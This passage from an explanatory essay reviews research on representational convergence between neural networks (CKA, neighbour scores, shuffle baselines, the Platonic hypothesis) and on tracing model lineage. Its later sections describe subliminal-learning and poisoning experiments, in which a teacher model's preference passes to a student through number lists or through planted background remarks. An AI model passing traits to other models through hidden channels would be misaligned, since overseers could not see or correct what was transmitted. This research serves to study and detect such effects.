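| Searching for variants that never arise | Whether a missing variant would have worked well | Training many networks of one architecture and recording which solutions never appear |
| Parallel replay | Whether other ancestors would give the same result | Retraining with a new seed and everything else unchanged |
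| Replay from frozen samples | Which earlier change mattered, without further tests | Restarting training from copies saved at different stages |
| Historical difference experiment | Whether longer separation would leave a lasting mark | Pretraining on different data, followed by identical post-training |
| Genome scan with a control group | Whether the shared changes produce the trait | Running the same search on models that should not share the trait |

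## Checking that two networks are more alike than chance

Two networks that have nothing in common can still get a high similarity score, depending on the number of neurons, the number of inputs and how researchers calculate it. Biologists handle the same problem by comparing C1 with the values that random evolution would produce on the same tree. Researchers who compare networks need a similar baseline, and much of the argument over the Platonic representation hypothesis is about which similarities remain once they apply one.

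### Two ways to compare representations

Neurons in one network have no counterparts in another, so researchers build a table for each network that records how similarly it represents each pair of inputs. They can compare these tables entry by entry because 1,000 inputs always produce 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, whether a layer has 768 neurons or 4,096.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every entry. Researchers first subtract the network's average activity from each representation, so that the numbers describe how an input differs from a typical one. For each pair of inputs, they then multiply the two lists of activity levels number by number and add up the results. This sum is large when both inputs raise and lower the same neurons. If K is one network's table and L is the other's, then

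CKA = sum of (K × L) ÷ √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. A score of 1 means that the tables match apart from their overall scale, and 0 means that activity in one network has no linear relation to activity in the other. Suppose each network has a single neuron, and three inputs produce activities of −1, 0 and 1 in the first network and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. The sum of K × L is then 1, the other two sums are both 4, and CKA is 1/√16, or 0.25.

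The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest pairs. For each input, researchers list the k inputs most similar to it in each network and work out what share of the names appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares. Here is an invented example with five animals and k = 2:

| Animal | Nearest two in network A | Nearest two in network B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
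| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, tuna | 0.5 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Tuna | Jellyfish, cat | Jellyfish, cat | 1 |
| Jellyfish | Tuna, dog | Tuna, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 0.8, but the chance level is 0.5. Each animal has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists of two would share half their names on average.

This score does not depend on the order of the names or the distance to each neighbour. If a network's large distances were all stretched but kept in the same order, its neighbour lists would stay the same, while its CKA with other networks could fall. The two measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same pair of networks without either being wrong.

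### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The present debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the field found the idea obvious and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

Huh's team tested 78 vision models on 19 tasks and found that models that solved many of the tasks had more similar neighbour lists than models that solved few. Their better-known experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each picture, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest in a language model. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting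 text were more similar to the vision models.

The scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, meaning a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, the first measure tried, showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The paper uses the neighbour score instead, partly because it may not matter exactly how similar a network makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the best-known evidence for the hypothesis came from the measure that showed the clearer trend.

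The paper proposes three pressures toward convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten. The second is capacity, because a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation, if one exists. The third is simplicity. Many internal solutions could fit the same data, but networks tend to find simple ones, and the paper suggests that this bias is stronger in larger networks. In biological terms, the demands of many tasks are a selection pressure, and the bias toward simple solutions is a constraint.

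None of these pressures determines what the networks converge on, so the paper adds a mathematical argument. It imagines the world as a series of events, each of which someone can record as a picture or a sentence. A common type of network learns which recordings tend to occur close together. After ideal training, the similarity it assigns to recordings a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

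If events a and b each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.9. For unrelated events, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same in both kinds of data, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would end up with the same table of similarities.

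Real data do not meet that condition, because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse and a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the similarity scores, so missing information probably explains part of the gap.

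They concede other limits too. Robotics had not shown the same level of convergence, and a system built for one narrow job may never need a general picture of the world. Developers often want machines that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Either preference could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

One of the paper's own results suggests that training history affects the score. CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images together with text, was more similar to the language models than the other vision models were. That similarity fell after further training to classify images.

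### How unrelated networks get high scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One source of chance similarity is the width of a layer, meaning its number of neurons. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. A wide layer filled with random numbers therefore gives a table with large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else. Any two such tables look much alike, which raises their CKA score. The chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs, and in simulations with pure noise the raw score approached 0.8. With a fixed number of inputs, adding neurons pushes CKA toward 1 whatever the true similarity of the networks.

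The other comes from depth, the number of layers. Researchers rarely know which layers should match, so they compare all of them and report the best pair. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 50. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects can create a trend that looks like convergence.

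The neighbour score is much less vulnerable to width, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs. With 1,024 inputs, each input has 1,023 possible neighbours. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's ten neighbours in one network has a 10/1,023 chance of being among its ten in the other. The expected score is therefore about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, about 16 times this level, although they chose the best pair of layers, which raises the chance level somewhat.

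### The shuffle test

Gröger and colleagues estimate the null baseline by shuffling one model's representations, so that the representation of a harbour photograph might be matched with that of a caption about a violinist, and recalculating the score. They repeat this several hundred times. Shuffling leaves each network's width, depth and internal layout unchanged, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and pick the best pair again each time, so that the baseline reflects the same selection.

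The next step is to set a threshold, τ. With 199 shuffles and the real score, there are 200 scores in all, and τ is the 190th from the bottom. An unrelated pair of networks will exceed it no more than 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

where s is the real score, and any result below zero counts as zero. A perfect match still scores 1.

Calibration can make a trend vanish, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small language model has a raw CKA of 0.60 with a vision model and a large one has 0.76. If the chance thresholds are 0.50 and 0.70, the calibrated scores are 0.10/0.50 and 0.06/0.30, both 0.2. The large model looked more similar to the vision model only because its chance threshold was higher.

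Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs, using 1,024 image–text pairs as in the original experiment. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score tracked the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
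|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | All pairs of inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | The ten nearest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | The hundred nearest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappears, while the trend in neighbour lists survives. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one, and the corrected version of CKA supports their conclusion more clearly. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the networks do have some global similarity, but CKA mostly failed to confirm that this similarity grows with capability.

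The researchers also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs and is sensitive to how close they are. After calibration, it showed almost no similarity between vision and language models. The models apparently place the same pictures near each other, but not at the same distances. The researchers found the same pattern between language and video models.

On this basis, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, named after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It holds that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods rather than on one complete geometry. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

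### The dispute over global structure

The Aristotelian hypothesis is based on a comparison between CKA and neighbour lists, which differ in two ways. CKA covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities, while neighbour lists cover only nearby inputs and ignore distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances.

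You et al. used a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through intermediate inputs. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. Some of these have to connect distant groups, such as pictures of animals and pictures of buildings, so the tree partly reflects the overall layout. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. They tested the same 204 pairs with the same calibration, and every pair again scored above chance. Similarity generally rose with capability, and the tree score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. They conclude that networks converge on global structure as well as local structure.

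That close match may have a simpler explanation. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise swapping that link in for a longer one would shorten the tree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining shared links still exceed their chance level, but Shi's team did not establish that they increase with model size. This considerably weakens the case that global similarity grows with model size.

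You's team also tested how much distances matter. They kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one less weight the more its relative length differed between the networks. Under a loose setting, where a twofold difference halves the weight, scores stayed at 83–86% of their original values. Under a strict one, where a 1% difference cuts the weight by almost two-thirds, they fell to 5–6%. The trend with capability also flattened as the rule became stricter. This is more informative than the lower scores, since a stricter rule can only lower them and some of the fall was inevitable. Like Gröger's team, You's team found much less evidence of convergence in distances than in relations.

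Shi and colleagues also dispute that calibration has disproved global convergence. They argue that calibration can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective number of dimensions a network uses. For the first LLaMA models, calibration turned a rising CKA trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. Whether large models are converging in their global geometry is still an open question, because the answer currently depends on how researchers choose the layers.

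### How detailed is the agreement?

Even the neighbour result depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be a lorry, and two networks can agree on it simply because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original pictures but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image–text pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

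In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car may be another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are sensible, but they do not match. Scores for pairs of models that use the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew, so the collection's size alone does not explain the fall. The similarity between vision and language also stayed stable when the team let k grow with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently.

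Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. Ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a far smaller region than ten out of 1,024, so the larger test compares the networks in finer detail. Koepke's team makes the same point, and the two teams differ mainly in what they think "convergence" requires. If it requires a full match at every level of detail, a score of 0.008 is poor evidence for it, but that score is still thousands of times the chance level in a collection of that size.

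Koepke's team also found that the link between language ability and similarity to vision models levels off for recent models. The captions may be part of the reason, since Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues in newer models when the captions are clean and informative enough. They also found that a vision model and a language model are still much less similar than two models of the same kind.

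### Why neighbours might match when distances do not

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They suggest that a network represents a thing as a sum of its attributes, so a wolf might be the sum of "animal", "furry", "four-legged" and "wild". They call a thing's set of attributes the signal, which is the same for every model. But each model weights the attributes differently, stores them in different directions and makes some errors because its training data are limited.

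Under this model, a wolf and a dog will be close together in any good network because they share most of their attributes. How close they are depends on whether the network gives more weight to "furry" or to "wild". Two networks can therefore have the same nearest neighbours for each item even if the distances between items differ.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features, here up to 128 out of 16,384. Neighbour lists based on these features usually matched better across models than those based on the original representations, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average representation also raised the similarity of every pair. The theory predicts both results, but the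 largest model they tested had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Bangachev's team also disagrees with Gröger's team about width. The calculation for random numbers may not apply to trained networks, whose representations are far from random. Bangachev's team suggests that a wider layer has more room to store attributes without interference, which would make wide networks more alike for a reason other than chance. However, Gröger's team also measured the chance level in real vision models, with the number of inputs held fixed, and found that it rose with width. Both effects are probably real. Calibration removes the chance similarity but should leave any similarity that wide networks gain from storing attributes with less interference.

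Despite these disputes, Gröger's, You's and Bangachev's teams agree that networks share relations between inputs well beyond chance, that more capable networks usually share more of them, and that exact distances match much less well.

Bangachev's team also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how errors usually shrink as a sample grows. The pattern held when the researchers compared only words of one grammatical type. Perhaps networks represent a thing more accurately when they encounter it more often. But common words are common in every model's training corpus, so the models may also agree because they were trained on more of the same usage.

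### What the shuffle test cannot separate

The shuffle test compares the real score with the score expected if the representations were unrelated. It doesn't distinguish between causes of similarity other than chance. A network compared with an exact copy of itself scores 1 before and after calibration. Alpaca would probably score very high against LLaMA, since its training started from LLaMA's weights.

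Similarity that comes from shared data can also pass this test. Suppose hundreds of websites repeat a false story that links a politician to a crime, and two language models learn to represent the politician and the crime as closely related. Shuffling the inputs destroys that agreement just as it destroys their agreement that Paris is in France, so both count as similarity above chance. Comparing a vision model with a language model makes direct copying less likely, but people chose the photographs, wrote the captions and supplied the category labels that some of the vision models learned from.

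Agreement between two networks also doesn't establish what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in bad light, researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether it represents dogs or something broader, such as dogs and dog-like shapes. Two networks could share both the state and the errors. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to find out how the rest of the network uses the state.

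A different baseline can also rule out explanations other than chance. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares models trained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Successive moments in a recording tend to resemble each other, and an ordinary shuffle destroys that continuity along with the pairing. The study therefore slides one model's whole sequence along the other's, which keeps the order of events but misaligns their timing. To pass, the models have to match better when their sequences are aligned than when they are shifted, so smoothness over time is not enough.

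Rearranging the inputs cannot show how much of the similarity between two networks comes from a shared training corpus, because the corpus has already shaped the weights of both. To estimate this effect, researchers need to compare pairs of networks trained on the same corpus with pairs trained on different corpora, keeping architecture, size and training method as similar as possible.

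## Tracing what models inherit from common sources and from each other

Researchers can only compare models with separate histories if they know what those histories are. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, usually publish part of this history. The leading commercial models are closed, meaning customers can exchange text with them but can't download the weights, and the companies keep most of the history private.

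### Routes of inheritance

Most large text corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers filter it in different ways, but two corpora with different names can still contain many of the same pages. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) compared how language models continue short pieces of text and found that the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families were hard to tell apart. Meta built OPT, the research group EleutherAI built Pythia, and an institute in Abu Dhabi built Falcon, all separately. But OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models had each learned from a version of Common Crawl, and Yax and colleagues offer this shared source as the explanation for the similarity.

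A developer can also start from someone else's trained weights. Microsoft's Orca 2 and the chatbot Vicuna were both built from Meta's Llama, but their documentation doesn't specify which version. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, found that Vicuna behaved most like the base Llama models and Orca 2 most like the chat versions, which is reasonable evidence of the version each started from.

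A tokenizer often comes with the weights, but a developer can adopt one separately. The most common tokenizer among the 305 models in the *LLM DNA* study came from Qwen2, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Distillation can happen between different companies' models. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, further trained Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own model. Wu and colleagues found that the resulting models behaved similarly to the Qwen3 models.

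AI-written text also gets into later corpora when crawlers collect it from the web. Its effect there is hard to isolate, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines a more concentrated case. The researchers had a Qwen model write documents in the style of Wikipedia, web pages and forum posts, each mentioning in passing that people love bears. Further training on the roughly 8,000 documents that remained after filtering raised the probability that a small Pythia model would name the bear as its favourite animal from 0.1% to about 28%. The experiment shows that a model can pick up a preference from background remarks in another model's prose, although the text a crawler collects would not be so one-sided.

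Developers share post-training data too. Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 were both trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers graded by GPT-4, so both inherited some of GPT-4's standards for a good answer. Companies also buy data from the same suppliers. Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data, had OpenAI, Google and Meta among its customers before Meta bought almost half of it in 2025. Companies rarely disclose what these orders contain.

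Finally, developers copy published methods. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 design features as invented independently three to five times each. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, still has four origins under a stricter count that requires different fields and no shared authors. But research groups with no authors in common can still read each other's papers, so some of these inventions may be inherited.

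A training recipe also leaves out some details. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia with the published settings and later found that a newer version of the training software used a different learning rate schedule. The retrained model behaved quite differently in their experiments.

Even for open models, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out, developers name a model's parent voluntarily and no system verifies what they report. Closed models are harder still:

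| Route | What an outsider can check in a closed model |
|---|---|
| Overlapping web corpora | Whether the model can recite distinctive passages, but not how much of the corpus overlaps |
| Reused weights | Whether outputs resemble those of a suspected parent, which is suggestive but not proof |
| Tokenizer | Often a good deal, since many services report how many tokens a text contains |
| Distillation | Whether outputs resemble the teacher's, though AI-written web text could have the same effect |
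| AI-written text in the corpus | Very little |
| Post-training data and suppliers | Only what companies or the press disclose |
| Published recipes | Only what companies disclose |

### Family trees built from behaviour

When records of models' ancestry are missing, researchers can try to reconstruct it from the text the models write. PhyloLM adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. It treats each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele, which is one of the variants a gene can have.

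Yax and colleagues first took 128 short fragments from a collection of mathematical web pages. A useful fragment has several plausible continuations, so "May the force be with" would not work because every model would add "you". They ran each model 32 times on each fragment and kept the first four characters of every continuation. They used characters instead of tokens because tokenizers divide text differently. One model may write "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den".

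The next step is to calculate how similar two models' continuations are. If p is the frequency of a continuation in one model and q its frequency in the other, then

similarity = sum of (p × q) ÷ √(sum of p² × sum of q²)

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The genetic distance is minus the natural logarithm of the similarity. Suppose there is only one prompt, with two possible continuations. Model A chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, model B 60% and 40%, and model C 10% and 90%. The similarity of A and B is 0.56 ÷ √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94, which gives a distance of 0.06. For A and C, the similarity is only 0.35 and the distance is 1.06.

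A standard procedure called neighbour joining turns these distances into a tree. It finds two models that are close to each other compared with their distances from the rest, and joins them at a branch point. It then treats the branch point as a single model and repeats until all the models are connected.

PhyloLM reproduced the known branching of five models descended from Mistral 7B, an open model. With prompts made from code, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. In a larger test with 111 open and 45 closed models, most known families formed clusters. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so only 14 of the closed models could continue exactly the same text as the open ones.

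Neighbour joining also misplaces ancestral models that are still available. In biology, the common ancestor of two species is usually extinct, so living species appear only at the tips of a tree. Mistral 7B, for example, belongs at a branch point, but the method puts it at a tip beside its descendants.

LLM DNA uses whole answers instead of four characters. Wu's team gave every model the same 600 questions, 100 from each of six standard tests. A separate program converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so "holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists. The team joined each model's 600 lists into one and multiplied it by a fixed table of random numbers, which compressed it to 128 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between models. Those 128 numbers are the model's "DNA", and neighbour joining builds a tree from the distances between different models' DNA.

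To test the method, the researchers took 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right about 92% of the time, compared with 74% with PhyloLM's distances. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions. Accuracy fell to 83% among models with the Qwen2 tokenizer, probably because these models are more alike in general.

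Such methods are better at finding close relatives than at reconstructing whole families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the single tokens they output. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to its documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But when the study divided its tree of models into 19 groups, they matched the real families barely better than chance, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A catch-all category for unrelated developers explains part of this poor match, but the deep branches of a behavioural tree are still much less reliable than its closest pairs.

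### Why these trees cannot test for inheritance

Suppose two models share habits, such as refusing the same unusual requests. A tree built from the models' outputs would put them on neighbouring branches whether they inherited those habits or developed them independently, so their position on the tree doesn't show inheritance. Independent contrasts have the same weakness if the tree comes from the traits under study, because the method would then treat convergence as relatedness and remove it.

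PhyloLM's distances between models also predicted their scores on standard tests, even for model families left out when fitting the prediction. The average correlation was 0.68. The method is therefore useful for estimating ability, but two models may look related partly because both are good at mathematics.

The *LLM DNA* study's reasoning is even more circular. When its classifier labelled undocumented pairs as related, Wu and colleagues examined these apparent errors and concluded that many reflected gaps in the records. This is plausible for two Qwen models. But their list of "undocumented relationships" also pairs Falcon-7B-Instruct with a Qwen coding model, and a small Qwen derivative with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. No public record connects the weights of the models in either pair. If every false positive can be counted as a newly discovered relationship, no result could show that the classifier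 mislabels convergence as descent.

Evidence of descent therefore has to come from something other than behaviour. Biologists corrected the grouping of horses with elephants by comparing molecules instead of teeth. The nearest equivalent for networks is to inspect the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from independent random weights. It relies on the fact that a network's neurons can change places without altering its output, provided their connections move with them. If two models started independently, the neurons in one have no counterparts in the other, so a copy of one with its neurons rearranged should match the other as well as the original does.

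As in the shuffle test, researchers then use many rearranged copies to find how well the models would match by chance. If the original ordering matches clearly better, the models probably share a starting point. Shared training data cannot cause a false alarm, because the result is valid whatever data the models learned from. Across 210 pairs of open models, the tests identified every pair with a common origin, even where one model had since been trained much further. The tests need the models' weights, so outsiders cannot apply them to closed models. They also cannot detect shared data, since two models that learned the same corpus from separate starting points would count as independent.

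A model's weights can also show that its documentation is wrong. EleutherAI released a set of small Pythia models for studying the effect of initialization, three of which supposedly started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues found that the weights did differ at step 0 of training but were identical to the original Pythia's at step 1, as if something had reset them. The finished models also showed signs of this. Some rows of a network's token table correspond to no real token, so training only shrinks them and doesn't change their direction. In all three models, these rows still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the original's. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have compared three near-copies while thinking they were testing different starting points.

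### A network of descent

Most of these methods can show that two models are related, but not which is the parent. Ogawa and colleagues work this out from the probabilities that models assign to texts. Suppose a developer trains a base model further on legal questions, and then trains the result on medical ones. The second descendant assigns higher probabilities than the base model to both legal and medical answers, while the first does so only for legal ones. Each descendant has gained one subject compared with its parent, which reveals the order.

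Ogawa's method identified the right parent 74% of the time in trees of seven or nine models, compared with at most 17% for guessing. But the researchers had the actual training examples, knew the original model and had a complete list of subjects. They also left out merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of two or more parents, because each model in a tree can have only one parent.

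Distillation causes the same problem for both Alpaca and DeepSeek's versions of Qwen. Vicuna is similar, since it started from Llama and then learned from conversations people had with ChatGPT. Neighbour joining will still produce a tree, because it produces one from any table of distances.

A network of descent, in which a model can have several parents, fits these cases better. The number of independent origins then depends on the trait. Vicuna and Llama may count as one case for knowledge of geography, which comes mostly from pretraining, and Vicuna and ChatGPT may count as one case for style of answering. To count origins, researchers need separate records for weights, corpora and post-training data.

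### A preference hidden in numbers

Experiments can measure inheritance directly, because researchers decide what passes from one model to another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model acquired its teacher's preference for an animal from data that never mentioned animals. They called this effect subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure. They instructed a Qwen model to love cats, gave it short lists of random numbers and had it continue each list with ten more. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 100,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked the copy which animal it loved, it named a cat in 42% of answers, up from 8% before training.

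Cloud's team had two reasons to think that teacher and student must start from the same model. As Tang and colleagues recount, preferences did not pass between models with independent initializations, and a mathematical argument suggested why. In a simplified version of that argument, suppose that learning to prefer owls raised two of the teacher's weights by 1 each, and that the output for some number prompt is the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output is now 3 higher than that of the student, which still has the original weights. To close the gap, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights, the second by twice as much as the first. This moves the student towards the owl-preferring teacher, although the prompt had nothing to do with owls.

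In a network with a different initialization, those two weights would have different functions, so there would be no reason to expect the same adjustment to produce a preference for owls. Amjith's November 2026 paper still describes a shared base model as a requirement.

Tang's team had already found otherwise in October. They used small versions of Pythia and of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and varied what teacher and student had in common. Each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. It then generated number sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. Control students trained on numbers from the same model without the preference. The researchers recorded how much more probability a student gave the animal than its matching control did:

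| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
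| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across types** | | |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians cover only the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same two models and the same animal. In Pythia pairs with both ingredients different, 81% of runs failed this test, so the typical run had no clear effect. But 5,010 runs passed, far more than chance would explain, since randomly relabelling students and controls produced more than 586 passes only 5% of the time. Shared initialization is therefore not necessary for the effect.

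### What close and distant kinship change

The medians are a poor guide to small differences because they leave out the failures. The median was higher with shared data order than without it (1.9 versus 0.8), but for the dog preference alone it was lower (3.3 versus 5.6). When Tang's team compared average rises across all runs, they found no significant difference between the two conditions.

Shared initialization helped in Pythia, where the average rise for dogs was about seven percentage points larger with it than without it. In OLMo it made no detectable difference. Pairs with the same initialization and different corpora did no better than pairs with both different. Among the mismatched OLMo pairs, those with the same corpus had the highest median, but those differences were not significant either.

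Transfer drops sharply as soon as teacher and student are no longer the same trained model. In Pythia, it fell from 35.3 to 6.0 when the data order changed. Tang's team also retrained Pythia with the original initialization, data order and software, but on eight processors instead of 32. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Training runs that share all three can therefore still produce models that are related but not identical, possibly because tiny rounding differences build up during training.

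All of these pairs are related to some degree. The three OLMo corpora take most of their text from Common Crawl, Pythia's corpus contains some of it too, and all the models are transformers. The "both different" condition therefore measures transfer between distantly related models, and the results do not show what would happen between models trained on entirely separate data.

The amount of transfer also doesn't measure how closely two models are related. A teacher and student copied from the same early checkpoint of Pythia's pretraining start with identical weights, yet little transfers between them. Transfer rises sharply for checkpoints from later in pretraining. Some checkpoints are better teachers than students, and swapping two models' roles can change the result greatly, so weak transfer may only mean that the student was a poor learner.

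Part of the signal is just how often each number appears, which is simpler than the theory of shared weights suggests. The team built sequences by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often each appeared in the teacher's output. These sequences retained 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A preference can evidently change how often a model writes particular numbers. If two models learned similar associations between numbers and words from overlapping text, a student might pick up the teacher's preference without sharing its weights, although the experiment did not test this.

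Another form of distillation passes on more information. The student writes its own continuation of an ordinary text, and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. With this method, preferences passed from teacher to student in all four kinds of Pythia pair, and the same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Preferences also passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including some from different developers.

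However, the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" even when the text contains no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none remained from the smaller Pythia to a larger one. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that distantly related models depend more on signals with a readable meaning, while identical models have an additional hidden channel.

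Even when a teacher and student start from the same checkpoint, the student does not inherit the teacher's preference exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that in 678 of 900 comparisons between such models, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Students may inherit a topic, a group of related traits or a real preference.

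A different initialization therefore does not rule out inheritance between two closed models from rival companies, even if one company removed every mention of a trait from the other's outputs before training on them. But the number experiments give little reason to attribute large similarities between rivals' models to hidden signals. Most transfer between distantly related models was small, and Pythia's strongest cross-model results often came after training that had damaged the student's language ability. Tang's evidence also comes mainly from small models and preferences for animals. Values are more likely to pass between companies' models through text that openly expresses them, which can happen even when the models are unrelated.

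## Retraining with one ingredient changed

Finished models usually differ in several ways at once, so if two companies' models have similar representations, an outsider can rarely tell which shared ingredient is responsible. Researchers can find out by training a network, changing one ingredient, training again from the start and checking whether the similarity remains. Unlike biologists such as Lenski, who replay evolution with bacteria, these researchers can replace the architecture, the optimiser or every number in the training data and leave the rest alone.

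The main drawback is that retraining a leading commercial model dozens of times would be far too expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small networks.

### Repeating patterns in numbers

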